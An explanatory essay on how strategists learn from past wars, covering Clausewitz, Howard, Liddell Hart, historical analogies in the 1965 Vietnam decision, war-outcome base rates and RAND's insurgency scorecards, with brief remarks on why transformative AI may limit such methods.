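# Learning strategy from past conflicts, and the limits of that method for transformative AI

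## What does it mean to learn strategy from past wars?

Learning strategy from past wars means studying them to judge which course of action is likely to work in a present or future conflict. Officers do it at staff colleges, political scientists do it with databases, and governments do it, often in a hurry, when they decide whether to fight, threaten or negotiate. The work ranges from close study of a single campaign to statistical analysis of every large war between states in the past two centuries. All of it assumes that something that was true in past wars will also be true in a war whose outcome is still unknown.

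### The basic terms

The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends". Japan's strategy against Russia in 1904, for example, was to cripple the Russian Pacific fleet by surprise, beat the Russian army in Manchuria quickly and have the American president broker a peace. The torpedo attack that opened the war was one part of that strategy. Betts was answering sceptics who think war is too complex and uncertain for any plan to control. After working through ten of their criticisms, he still thought the prospects of carrying out a particular strategy successfully were weak at best. If the sceptics were wholly right, plans would have no steady connection to outcomes, and we could not learn strategy from past wars.

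A case is a past war, campaign, crisis or technology that a researcher treats as a unit of evidence. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 is a case, and so is the arrival of the atomic bomb for someone who studies how states react to new weapons.

A historical analogue is a past case that someone believes resembles a present one closely enough to inform a decision about it. The most familiar example is the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia; politicians have cited it ever since to argue against concessions to dictators. Gural's *Is This Another Munich?* describes the reasoning as an inference that two events alike in one respect may be alike in many others. The mathematician George Polya set a stricter standard. Under his definition, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes, two systems are analogous only if their parts are related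 in the same ways and someone can state those relations clearly, so a shared feature such as a similar leader or location is not enough.

A strategic pattern is a claim that, under stated conditions, a course of action makes an outcome more likely. One old example is the soldiers' rule of thumb that an army with three times its opponent's strength will probably win the battle. Because the conditions are part of the claim, this rule about battles may or may not hold for whole wars.

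A reference class is a set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to estimate the new case's likely outcome, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that set. For example, in *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut examined how often the state that started a war won it, using 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Two databases disagree about some of the outcomes, so the percentages here are averages of the two.

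| Reference class | Wars | Initiator won |
|---|---|---|
| All large interstate wars, 1815–1991 | 79 | 55% |
| Wars up to 1900 | 32 | 73% |
| Wars from 1901 | 47 | 43% |
| Wars since 1945 | 23 | 33% |
| Initiator at least three times as strong | 38 | 62% |
| Initiator weaker than its target | 30 | 50% |

A weaker state considering war in 1990 belonged to several of these classes at once, so its advisers could have accurately quoted odds of 55%, 50% or 33%. The choice of wars matters as much as the choice of period. Lindley and Schildkraut cite an earlier count of great-power wars by Wang and Ray, which found that initiators won 67% of those in the twentieth century. The figure for all large interstate wars was 43%.

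Transformative AI is a term from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that took over most of the world's research and production would qualify. This threshold is much higher than the everyday sense of "transformative" implies, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) placed the changes AI was then bringing to business, and even the mass surveillance it had made possible, far below this threshold.

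### Three routes from past to present

People who want guidance from past wars can reason from one similar war, compare a few in depth, or look for patterns across many. They can use any of these methods to study whether a weaker state should attack first.

Scholars need to define "weaker" before they can collect cases, because where they set the threshold changes which wars are included. The term depends on the opponent: in an example from Arreguin-Toft (2001), Italy in 1935 was weak compared with Nazi Germany but strong compared with Ethiopia. Arreguin-Toft calls a state strong only if its material power, measured by population and armed forces, is at least ten times its opponent's. In the table above, a state counts as weaker if it has less than half of the two sides' combined power.

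The quickest way to learn strategy from past wars is to reason from a single precedent, and Japan's navy is a well-documented example. In February 1904, Japan began a war it went on to win with a surprise attack on Port Arthur, the Russian base in Manchuria. When Mitsuo Fuchida led the first aircraft over Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and saw the American battleships at anchor, he wondered, according to the writer Steven Weingartner, whether the Americans had never heard of Port Arthur. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who pressed for the raid, had believed since 1930 that a navy smaller than America's should open with a staggering blow from the air, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. His memorandum of January 1941, as summarised in an account from the Hoover Institution, gave reasons beyond the precedent. The existing plan was to wait for the American fleet and fight it near Japan, but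 the navy had never managed to win that battle in wargames, exercises in which officers play the opposing sides. In a long war, American industry would also wear Japan down.

Weingartner's comparison shows that Japan's attacks in 1904 and 1941 were similar but that its finances and diplomacy had changed. In 1904 Britain and the United States favoured Japan, a New York bank lent it much of the money for the war, and days before the attack the Japanese government arranged to send a diplomat to America to prepare for a mediated peace. By 1941 Britain and the United States were the enemy, and nobody was left to mediate. Weingartner writes popular history, and some of the article's claims are guesses, such as the claim that Russia would have won with another six months. But the differences in finance and diplomacy are documented, and they are the kind of relation between parts that Polya had in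 mind. The attack on Port Arthur also failed to do what its planners wanted. It damaged three major ships, which the Russians repaired, and the Japanese army's siege guns eventually destroyed the squadron.

The same war that supported striking first also supported waiting for the enemy. At Tsushima in 1905, the Japanese fleet waited for a Russian fleet to arrive and then annihilated it, and the plan that Yamamoto wanted to replace followed that model.

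A common problem with relying on a single past conflict is that the choice of conflict largely determines the advice. In March 2025 Yurij Holowinsky and Keith Dickson published an open letter that drew on Finland's experience since 1940 to advise Ukraine's president on ending the war with Russia. Small Wars Journal's *Learning From History* (2025), written in reply, pointed to the Dutch in 1672, who lost much of their territory to France and its allies, fought on until the war widened, and got the land back. The reply does not recommend the Dutch course to Ukraine, since Louis XIV, unlike Russia, had no nuclear weapons. It urges advisers to look for what usually happens in similar cases. Optimists compared Ukraine's 2023 offensive with Normandy, but it made little headway, like many similar attacks in the First World War and the Iran–Iraq War. The point is fair, although the essay does not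 count such attacks, and it names two that went well, at Messines in 1917 and around Kharkiv in 2022.

Comparing a few cases in depth is somewhat slower, but it provides a check on the analogue. Paul (1994), in the *Conclusion* to *Asymmetric Conflicts*, examined six wars that the weaker side began. Malin, reviewing the book, lists them: Japan against Russia in 1904, Japan at Pearl Harbor in 1941, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Pakistan's offensive in Kashmir in 1965, Egypt's in the Sinai in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982. Paul scored each case from 0 to 10 on four factors: the two sides' strategic calculations, short-term changes in offensive capability, alliances with great powers, and the domestic power structure. A second table gave scores for occasions when leaders considered war but held back. A strategy of limited aims stood out as a factor. In this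 strategy, the attacker seizes something quickly and leaves the stronger side to decide whether taking it back is worth a long war.

Paul's scores are one scholar's judgements in numerical form. In the *Introduction*, Paul asks why a weaker state starts a war against a stronger one, which is slightly different from a planner's question of whether starting such a war benefits the weaker state. Of the six wars, only the war of 1904 ended in a clear victory for the side that began it. Egypt failed to retake the Sinai by force but later recovered it by treaty, which is close to what many historians think President Sadat intended. One success in six can't be treated as a base rate, though, because Paul chose the cases to explain a puzzling decision, not to represent weaker attackers in general.

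Studying many cases is meant to supply that missing rate. Lindley and Schildkraut measured each side's power with an index built from military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel output, urban population and total population. Their counts add up to 17 wins in 30 wars for weaker initiators by one database and 13 in 30 by the other, an average of 50%. Stronger initiators won 58% of 49 wars. A gap of about eight points between groups this small could easily be due to chance. Initiators that were stronger than their targets, but less than three times as strong, even did worse than the weaker ones.

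Weaker initiators had about an even chance in this study, but "initiator" mostly means the side that wanted to change the status quo, which is not always the side that fired first. In 17 of the 79 wars, none of the states listed as seeking change had made the first attack in strength. The 50% therefore describes weaker challengers in general, including some who let the other side open the fighting. This definition is reasonable because a strict first-military-action rule can give odd results, and one database that uses it lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War.

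One route can inform another. Lindley and Schildkraut planned to use their statistics to pick wars for closer study, such as those that a strong initiator lost to a weak target, because they could not learn from the statistics alone what the leaders had miscalculated.

### What a pattern needs

A pattern drawn from past wars can guide a decision only if five conditions hold. There must be enough cases, with reliable records. The people in those cases must have done different things. Researchers must be able to separate the effect of an action from the circumstances in which leaders chose it. And the causes that produced the old cases must also produce the new one.

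The number of relevant cases shrinks quickly as the question gets more specific. Of thirty wars with a weaker initiator, outside states joined only seven, and in only three of those seven did the initiator have less than a quarter of the combined power. A rule that fits three wars perfectly probably reflects accidents of those wars, which statisticians call overfitting. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations try to learn more from rare events by studying each one in much greater detail and by treating near misses and imagined alternatives as if they were further experience. Both methods provide more material to think about, but no more independent cases.

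Databases of past wars are less reliable than they look. For 32 of the 79 wars, figures on military spending or personnel are missing for at least one side. The two databases also disagree about outcomes, with one recording a clear win for the initiator in 48 wars and the other in 39. Disagreements of that size can erase a measured advantage of only a few points for one strategy over another.

Differences in what states did are easy to overlook because wars leave more traces than decisions not to fight. A list of wars includes the weaker states that went to war but omits those that stayed at peace, so it cannot show whether those that fought did better than if they had waited. Paul tries to correct this on a small scale with a second table, of wars that were considered but not begun.

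Even if the list included states that waited, leaders do not choose at random whether or whom to attack. Lindley and Schildkraut cite work by Gartner and Siverson suggesting that initiators tend to pick targets they expect to fight alone. Initiators won about 61% of the wars that no outside state joined, but only 22% of the nine in which someone came to the target's aid. Part of the apparent benefit of attacking may therefore come from having an isolated enemy. This is selection bias, error that arises because the cases, or the actions taken in them, were not a fair sample. Japan in 1904 poses the same problem in a single case, because it had both surprise and foreign money, and their effects are hard to separate.

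Applying a finding to a case that differs from the ones it came from is called transport, and it can fail even when the finding was sound. A leader in 1900 could have seen that, over the previous century, states that started wars with three times their opponent's power won around 80% of them. After 1900, such states won 45%. The earlier figure was accurate, but something about war had changed. Lindley and Schildkraut listed possible causes (nationalism, stronger defences, more states coming to the target's aid) but could not say which was responsible.

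Transformative AI makes it harder to find enough comparable cases and to assume that the same causes still operate. Karnofsky's definition names two past transitions of the required size, and neither was a war. Planners can add smaller cases, such as nuclear weapons or earlier arms races, but these resemble transformative AI less. The patterns in this literature also come from conflicts in which human leaders gave orders to human organisations and had days or months to think. If AI systems did much of the research, planning or fighting, different causes might be at work, and scholars disagree about how much of the old evidence would still apply.

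## How do strategists draw lessons from individual wars?

Strategists usually take a lesson from a single war in one of two ways. They analyse the war until they think they know why it went as it did, or they reason from its resemblance to a present crisis. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who had fought against Napoleon, set a high standard for the first method in the 1820s. The second is much faster, and governments rely on it under pressure.

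### Clausewitz on the use of examples

Clausewitz argued in *On War* that soldiers need history because pure reasoning about war soon reaches its limits. A soldier can work out by reasoning alone that an iron ball travelling at a thousand feet per second will smash a body in its path, but not whether a mass of infantry will stand firm under hours of cannon fire or scatter after a few shots. Europe at the time had troops of both kinds.

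Armies adopt most practices without historical proof, by repeating what works and copying it from each other until it becomes normal. Someone needs specific cases to overturn an accepted method, confirm a doubtful one or introduce a new one. Clausewitz listed four uses for a historical example, each with its own standard of evidence.

| Use of the example | What the writer must supply |
|---|---|
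| Explain an idea | A brief mention (an invented case would also do) |
| Show an idea applied, with the small circumstances that a general rule leaves out | A fuller account, whose accuracy is still secondary |
| Prove that something is possible | One undoubted fact |
| Prove a theory | A searching analysis of everything in the case that bears on it |

Frederick the Great's fortified camp at Bunzelwitz in 1761 illustrates the third use. The camp held, which shows that fortified camps can work under some conditions, and a writer who claims no more than that need only mention it. But one success can't establish a strategic pattern, because the camp might have survived for reasons unrelated to its walls, and only the fourth use examines the causes.

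Clausewitz's own example was an attack by widely separated columns meant to converge on the enemy, which he thought very risky for an army without a clear advantage in numbers. The Austrians attacked Bonaparte this way at Rivoli in 1797 and lost, but citing Rivoli alone proves nothing, since they might have lost anyway. The writer has to show how the separation helped to cause the defeat, for example that the defender beat one column before another could arrive. Tracing the causes also shows how far to condemn the method, which Clausewitz thought it would be mistaken to condemn entirely.

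He allowed that several cases could partly make up for missing detail, because the unknown circumstances should cancel out. Statistical studies of war rest on much the same idea. But he had seen writers touch on three or four battles and present them as strong evidence. For anything that happens often, such lists are worthless, because one writer can name a dozen defeats of converging columns and another can name a dozen victories. So for a new or doubtful claim, he judged one thoroughly analysed case far more instructive than ten superficial ones.

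This is a good argument against hand-picked lists, but not against complete ones. A researcher who found every battle with converging columns, including the losses, would learn how often the method worked, which even a thorough analysis of one battle can't show. Thorough analysis also has a weakness. Saying that the Austrians lost because they were separated implies that they would have done better together, but they didn't fight that battle together, so there is no record of how it would have gone.

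Clausewitz observed that people who studied the same events could reach opposite conclusions. Some admired Daun, the Austrian commander in the Seven Years' War, as a model of prudence, while others thought him timid. Writers blamed Napoleon's defeat in Russia in 1812 both on too much energy and on too little. Clausewitz thought they disagreed because they hadn't studied the events closely enough to see how one led to another.

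Clausewitz preferred recent wars, partly because they have fuller records and partly because they resemble present wars more closely. He would go back about as far as the War of the Austrian Succession, which began in 1740. He considered the War of the Spanish Succession, a generation earlier, too different because firearms were less developed and cavalry was still the main arm. He made an exception for questions that don't depend on detail. While Hannibal was still in Italy, the Romans attacked Carthage's possessions in Spain and Africa, and Clausewitz thought this indirect way of defending a country was still worth studying two thousand years later.

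### Howard's three rules

The British historian Michael Howard fought in Italy in the Second World War and later helped to translate *On War*. In a lecture to an audience of mostly serving and retired officers in 1961, published as *The Use and Abuse of Military History*, Howard gave three rules for studying war:

- Width: follow warfare over a long period, because only then can you tell what changes from what persists.
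- Depth: study a campaign through many kinds of sources, until the historian's tidy account gives way to the confusion of the real events.
- Context: relate campaigns to the politics, economies and societies of the states that fought them.

These rules have become the best-known part of the lecture, but Kitchen and Mitchell (2022), in *Michael Howard and the Historian's Craft*, point out that the rules fill less than a quarter of it. Howard spends much of the rest warning officers about the histories they read. Regimental histories protect the regiment's reputation, and even honest historians give battles an order that the participants never saw. Kitchen and Mitchell also note that when Clausewitz asked for depth he wanted the chain of causes, whereas Howard wanted varied sources and a sense of how uncertain the story was.

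Howard nonetheless saw a close and depressing resemblance between the Austrian commanders who faced Bonaparte in Italy in 1796–97 and the British commanders who faced Rommel in the North African desert in 1941–42. Both groups worried too much about security and made similar mistakes as a result. The comparison passes the test of width rather well because weapons, transport and communications had all changed in the intervening 145 years. Whatever the commanders had in common probably wasn't a product of their equipment.

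In Clausewitz's scheme, though, it reaches only the third use, showing that capable armies can make the same mistake in very different wars. To show that caution loses campaigns, Howard would have needed to consider cautious commanders who won. Montgomery, as methodical a general as any in that war, beat Rommel in the same desert, at El Alamein in the autumn of 1942, with far more men and tanks. Caution may be a serious fault when the two sides are roughly equal but a minor one when a general is strong enough to wait.

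Officers in the audience asked whether patterns in history could help them to predict. Howard answered that an operational analyst studies the past to find out how to do something better now. Historians also find patterns, Howard said, but they have more complicated reasons for looking and should admit how subjective the patterns are. Howard had once lectured on the Italian campaign to young officers who wanted to know what use it was to them, and fell back on a joke by the German general von Senger that the lesson was not to invade Italy from the bottom. There was something to say about supply, intelligence and morale, but Howard thought that the circumstances of 1943–45 could never recur.

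### Liddell Hart's count

The British infantry officer Basil Liddell Hart had to survey the whole history of war when he became military editor of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in the 1920s. He concluded that the usual method, studying one or two campaigns exhaustively, was misleading because weapons and conditions change so much between wars. He argued that if the same effect followed the same cause in twenty or so cases from different ages, the link was probably real.

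Liddell Hart thought the link was the indirect approach. On this view, commanders win decisively by coming at the enemy in a way the enemy doesn't expect, such as marching on the supply lines, to upset the enemy's balance before the main blow. *Liddell Hart's Big Idea* (Danchev, 1999) recounts that his book on the approach appeared in 1929 and grew through four more editions, the last of which sold over 100,000 hardback copies in the United States alone. The book still influences official British doctrine.

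Liddell Hart's most famous evidence for the indirect approach is his survey of thirty wars, from the Persian invasions of Greece to the Russo-Japanese War, which included more than 280 campaigns. Meilinger, in *Basil H. Liddell Hart*, cites the 1954 edition, *Strategy*, for the result that only six campaigns succeeded through a direct approach to the enemy's main army. The six ended at Issus and Gaugamela (Alexander), Friedland and Wagram (Napoleon), and Sadowa and Sedan (the Prussians in 1866 and 1870).

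The success rate for direct approaches is the six successes divided by the number of campaigns in which someone tried a direct approach, not by all 280. Liddell Hart doesn't give that number in his conclusions. He names about 26 campaigns that were clearly both indirect and decisive, and mentions many borderline ones. If 200 of the 280 campaigns were direct, then direct approaches succeeded 3% of the time and indirect ones about a third of the time. If only 30 were direct, the rates would be 20% and about 10%, and the direct approach would look better. Liddell Hart did say that most generals choose the direct approach, which points towards the first calculation, but readers have to take this on trust.

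They also have to trust the labels, because Liddell Hart alone decided what counted as indirect. Meilinger, a retired American air force colonel who admires the indirect approach, complains that Liddell Hart switched between levels of war as it suited him. The Gallipoli landings of 1915 were indirect at the level of grand strategy, Sherman's march through Georgia at the level of the campaign, and Frederick's attack at Leuthen at the level of battlefield tactics. Anyone free to choose the level afterwards can find something indirect in almost any victory. Meilinger also accuses Liddell Hart of selecting campaigns to fit a thesis he already held.

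The Russo-Japanese War shows how much strategists' conclusions depend on how they classify each war. Liddell Hart classed Japan's strategy as direct and its result as indecisive, because the fighting left Japan exhausted and lucky to get peace from an enemy that had used less than a tenth of its available forces. But Japan opened the war with a surprise attack on Port Arthur and got most of what it wanted from the treaty, so another scholar could reasonably have classed the war as an indirect success.

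In principle, a decisive victory by frontal attack over an enemy who was neither surprised nor off balance could have refuted Liddell Hart. In practice, he had an explanation for each candidate, including the six he had identified himself. Alexander's two battles followed a grand strategy that had already shaken the Persian empire. Napoleon had tried something indirect first both times. The Prussian plans of 1866 and 1870 were direct, but accidents of deployment put Prussian armies on the enemy's flank, so he counted those victories as partly indirect. As Danchev observes, the approach did not even have to be intentional. Failures did not count against the theory either. Liddell Hart thought that Gallipoli would have achieved far more if London had supported it properly.

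Liddell Hart defined an indirect approach by its effect, the dislocation of the opponent's mind and dispositions. Armies that have just lost decisively nearly always look dislocated, so the outcome influences whether the winner's approach is classified as indirect. Holden Reid (2013), in *Michael Howard and Evolving Ideas About Strategy*, found "vagueness and elasticity" in the concept for similar reasons.

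A fair test of Liddell Hart's indirect approach would define the term first, include the indirect approaches that failed, and have people who didn't know the outcome classify each campaign from its plans. Finding such people is nearly impossible for famous campaigns, since anyone qualified to judge them knows who won. His narrower maxim, that no general is justified in attacking directly an enemy who is firmly in position, is much less original but much easier to check, because an observer can see the position and the attack before the result.

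### What analogies did in 1965

Governments rarely have time for Clausewitz's kind of analysis. On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against it, and three other advisers attacked his case in turn. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

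Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, writes an argument from historical analogy as AX:BX::AY:BY. For example, one might argue that Munich (A) involved Western indolence (X) and led to a world war (Y), so Vietnam (B), which also involves Western indolence, will lead to a world war too. The first three terms are supposedly known, and the fourth is inferred from them. The formula doesn't test whether indolence caused the earlier war, or whether Vietnam differs from Czechoslovakia in a way that would change the outcome.

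Khong wanted to know whether analogies of this kind influenced the decision or were only rhetoric. Khong argues that an analogy helps a decision-maker do six things: define the situation, see what is at stake, find possible responses, and judge each response's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. In 1965, decision-makers relied mainly on three analogies, which led to different conclusions.

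The Munich analogy suggested that giving way in Vietnam might lead to a much larger war, as giving way to Hitler had, but it offered little guidance on how to fight. Korea, the analogy that officials used most, was more specific. In 1950 a communist North had invaded a South that the United States supported, and American troops had saved the South. They had then advanced towards the Chinese border and brought China into the war. An official who had Korea in mind would expect intervention to work, but would also want to increase the pressure gradually so that China stayed out. The third analogy was Dien Bien Phu, the French base whose fall in 1954 ended France's war in Vietnam. Ball used it to argue that the Americans would lose as the French had, but he did not persuade the others.

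Khong used declassified papers and interviews with many of the officials, including Ball. Khong counted the analogies they used in public and in private, since people should use a comparison less often in private if its only purpose is to sell a policy. Khong also checked which of the available options each analogy favoured, and concluded that the three analogies together can account for the American choices. The fit with Korea is the most impressive part, because a general fear of appeasement would not explain why Johnson sent troops but held back from heavier attacks on the North.

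Domestic politics might explain Johnson's middle course in Vietnam, though. Record (1998), in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, argues that Johnson's fear of a backlash for being soft on communism did as much as anything else to bring about the war. A president who feared both that backlash and the effect of full mobilisation on the rest of the government's programme would have chosen a middle course even if he knew nothing about Korea. The two explanations predict much the same decision, so we can't tell which mattered more from how well the policy fits the Korean precedent. Record does think Munich was perhaps the strongest influence outside domestic politics.

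It is also hard to tell whether leaders use an analogy to decide or to persuade. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that since the attacks of 2001 leaders have increasingly chosen analogies to justify policies they favour on ideological grounds. One of Mumford's earlier examples is a letter that the British prime minister Anthony Eden sent to President Eisenhower during the Suez crisis of 1956, comparing Egypt's President Nasser to Hitler. Mumford presents the letter as an attempt to win American support, while Khong uses the same comparison to show how Eden came to believe that Britain had to act. Both interpretations are probably right, since people often argue from what they believe.

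The way leaders arrive at their analogies gives some reason for worry. Mumford cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that politicians favour events they lived through, events that marked their generation, and the last war. Clausewitz also recommended drawing on recent wars, but his reasons were that they were better documented and more like the present. A leader who remembers a war vividly may know little about why it turned out as it did. *Analogies at War* found that once officials adopt an analogy, they may fill gaps in their information with facts from the old case and keep to their first view as contrary evidence builds up.

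Analogies can also help. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy worried about stumbling into war as Europe had in 1914, and about appearing to carry out a Pearl Harbor against a small country. According to Khong, these two comparisons made Kennedy's advisers more cautious, which helped lead to a naval blockade instead of an air strike.

### Neustadt and May's lists

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed a simple way to avoid relying on the first analogy that comes to mind. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advised decision-makers to start by listing, in separate columns, what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. The next step is to list how the present resembles and differs from each past case that someone has mentioned or that is likely to influence them. The aim is to understand the situation,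 and exactly what is worrying about it, before debating what to do.

Cambodia's seizure of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 shows why the third column, for presumptions, matters. President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, thought of the *Pueblo*, which North Korea had taken in 1968 and whose crew it had held through long negotiations. They knew Cambodia had seized the ship, but they presumed it meant to humiliate the United States, as they believed North Korea had. Ford sent a rescue force. The crew came home, but more rescuers died in an accident than there were hostages.

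For July 1965, an official with an hour to spare might have produced lists like these:

| Past case | Like Vietnam in 1965 | Unlike Vietnam in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Outside powers had to decide whether to resist pressure on a weaker state | Germany was a great power that could overrun much of Europe |
| Korea, 1950 | A communist North fought a South with American backing, and China was next door | A regular army invaded across a border, whereas much of the war in South Vietnam was a guerrilla war |
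| France's war, to 1954 | A foreign army fought a communist-led movement in the same country | France was trying to keep a colony and had much smaller resources |

The main weakness of the method is that the table doesn't show which differences matter. On 30 June 1965, three weeks before Lodge's outburst, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy sent Johnson a memorandum on whether the French defeat of 1954 was a useful guide to America's prospects. It began with the real difference that France had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule, against a revolution for national independence. But a difference weakens an analogy only if it would change the outcome, and the guerrillas' ability to hide, recruit and outlast a foreign army did not obviously depend on whether that army wanted a colony. Officials can therefore use a list of differences to dismiss an unwelcome precedent as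 easily as to resist a tempting one.

Neustadt and May proposed another test that addresses part of this problem. They called it Alexander's question, after a doctor who asked in 1976 what new evidence would change the American government's plan to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. By this test, officials who presume that bombing will make North Vietnam negotiate should say in advance how much bombing without negotiation would change their minds. Events can then show that the presumption is wrong, a possibility Liddell Hart never quite allowed for the indirect approach.

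### Early lessons from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine meets both of Clausewitz's conditions for a useful example because it is recent and drones and phones have filmed it in unusual detail. Critics have also revived an old analogy by comparing diplomacy with Russia to Munich. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* replies that arguments by analogy have the same logic and the same flaw, whether the decision is where to take a date or whether to invade Iraq.

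Armies want more practical lessons, above all about small drones, but observers who know the front in Ukraine well disagree about how effective these drones are. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that they accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine was damaging or destroying. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who had served in a Ukrainian drone team, was less impressed. In an essay for War on the Rocks that June, he reported that 43% of his team's sorties with explosive drones hit their target, or fewer if aborted missions were counted. He added that many of the targets had already been hit by another weapon, and that mortars could have done much of the work more cheaply.

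These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Jajcay's is a success rate per flight. Watling and Reynolds give a share of all losses, which can be high even when most drones miss, if enough are launched. They thought that 60–80% of Ukraine's explosive drones failed to reach a target. The share also depends on what else Ukraine had to fire. For much of the war it was short of artillery shells, so it used drones for jobs that guns would otherwise have done. An army with plenty of shells therefore can't tell from the 60–70% figure how many of its guns it could safely replace with drones.

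## What have comparisons of many wars found?

Researchers can avoid the gap in Liddell Hart's count by comparing every war of a given kind, including the lost ones. The best-known attempt concerns insurgencies, wars in which an armed group fights a government for control of a country or part of it. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the American government, published the first version in 2010 and a larger one in 2013. Both include a simple checklist that correctly separates all the governments that won from those that lost.

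### How the researchers chose and coded the wars

RAND's *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), by Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill, covers the 30 most recent insurgencies that had already ended, the earliest of which began in 1978. The researchers drew them from an existing list of 89 insurgencies between 1934 and 2008. The list excluded coups and included only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people in total, at least 100 a year on average and at least 100 on each side.

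Including every war that meets a rule prevents hand-picking, but leaving out unfinished wars tends to underrepresent very long ones, which are more likely to be still going on. The 30 wars lasted about eight years on average, compared with about twelve for all the finished insurgencies on the longer list. Foreign troops were the main force on the government's side in only three of the 30. The government's side lost all three, but American officials can't learn much from so few cases about wars that the United States would fight abroad.

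The researchers divided each war into two to five phases, starting a new one when either side changed its approach or the circumstances shifted sharply. They answered 76 yes-or-no questions about each phase, such as whether the government had resettled civilians. Most of the results come from the phase of each war that the researchers judged decisive. In Nagorno-Karabakh, this was the second of three phases, when Armenian rebels took most of the territory they wanted. The government began to win it back in the third phase, but Russia forced a settlement before it could finish.

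A government won outright if it stayed in power, kept its territory and made no major concessions. If it survived but conceded a lot, the researcher responsible for the case decided which side had done better. Some of these decisions are debatable. Papua New Guinea counts as a loss for the government, but a reader commenting on Small Wars Journal's *Counterinsurgency study is much more than a checklist* (2010) objected that Bougainville, the island that had tried to secede, was still part of the country. The government scored −6 on the checklist, so if the war had counted as a win, the scores would no longer have matched every outcome.

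Answering 76 questions about 86 phases took more than 6,500 judgements, and RAND accepted that some were probably wrong. The team met regularly to agree on definitions but lacked the resources to have two people score each war independently. Random mistakes would mostly make patterns harder to detect. Hindsight is a more serious problem, as it was for Liddell Hart's idea of dislocation, because a researcher who knows that an army lost may find it easier to conclude that it failed to adapt.

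### Qualitative comparative analysis

Most statistical methods cannot separate the effects of dozens of factors with only thirty wars, and thirty is too many to compare in detail by eye. The researchers therefore used qualitative comparative analysis, a method developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin. It treats each war as a combination of conditions that are either present or absent, and looks for the simplest combinations that account for the outcomes.

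The first step is to build a truth table, which has one row for each combination of conditions. The table below uses three conditions from RAND's data. "Communicated" means the government met at least two of seven standards for dealing with the public, such as keeping its credibility with people in the area of conflict. "Adapted" means its forces adjusted to changes in what the rebels did. "Development" means it met both of the study's standards for development work.

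| Communicated | Adapted | Development | Wars | Government wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 14 | 0 |

The second step is to compare rows that have the same outcome and differ in only one condition. The first two rows differ only in development, and the government won in both, so we can drop development from the explanation. The remaining expression, "communicated and adapted", covers all eight wins and none of the losses. We can't drop either of these conditions, because two governments communicated without adapting, six adapted without communicating, and all eight of those governments lost. In Ragin's method, an expression that can't be shortened further is a prime implicant.

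The table also shows a limit of the method. Three conditions allow eight combinations, but only five occurred. No government did development work without also communicating and adapting, so these wars can't show whether development would have helped a government that did neither.

This problem grows quickly with more conditions. The researchers tested twelve approaches that were each associated with victory when examined separately. Twelve conditions allow 4,096 combinations, but the 30 wars contained only 18. Sixteen different explanations fitted every outcome. The shortest used one condition, whether the government had cut at least three of the rebels' sources of tangible support (such as recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and safe havens). All eight governments that did this won, and the other 22 lost.

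The method could not distinguish between the sixteen because every winner had followed at least eight of the twelve approaches and no loser had followed more than three. RAND summarized this by saying that good practices "run in packs", but the finding doesn't explain why they do. A rich and competent state might follow all twelve approaches well but win mainly because of its wealth and competence.

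### The two scorecards

Since the researchers couldn't rank the practices, they added them up. The 2010 scorecard lists 15 good factors and 12 bad ones, and a government's score is its number of good factors minus its number of bad ones. Peru had 13 good and 2 bad in its war against the Shining Path, for a score of +11. Somalia's government, which fell, had 1 good and 10 bad, for a score of −9. Every government with +5 or more won, every government with 0 or less lost, and none scored in between.

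RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) added 41 wars, for a total of 71, and moved the starting point back to 1944. The perfect result covers only 59 of them. The researchers excluded eleven wars because they thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome, whatever the government's forces did. These were the wars in Palestine, Indochina, Kenya, Cyprus, Namibia, South Africa and Rhodesia, and the independence wars in Algeria, Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. They also excluded Colombia's civil war of 1948–58 because it had no clear winner.

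| | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars scored | 30 | 59 |
| Government wins | 8 | 28 |
| Good and bad factors | 15 and 12 | 15 and 11 |
| Highest score in a loss | 0 | −1 |
| Lowest score in a win | +5 | +2 |

It is reasonable to remove the colonial wars, because military success meant something different in them. Britain suppressed the Mau Mau revolt in Kenya and still left within a few years. But it is much easier to see in hindsight that colonial rule was ending. A French officer in Algeria in 1956 did not know that researchers would later exclude his war, and a planner today can't be sure whether a current war belongs in a similar category. The scorecard's perfect record therefore applies only to wars in which good practice could change the result, and identifying those wars requires a judgment.

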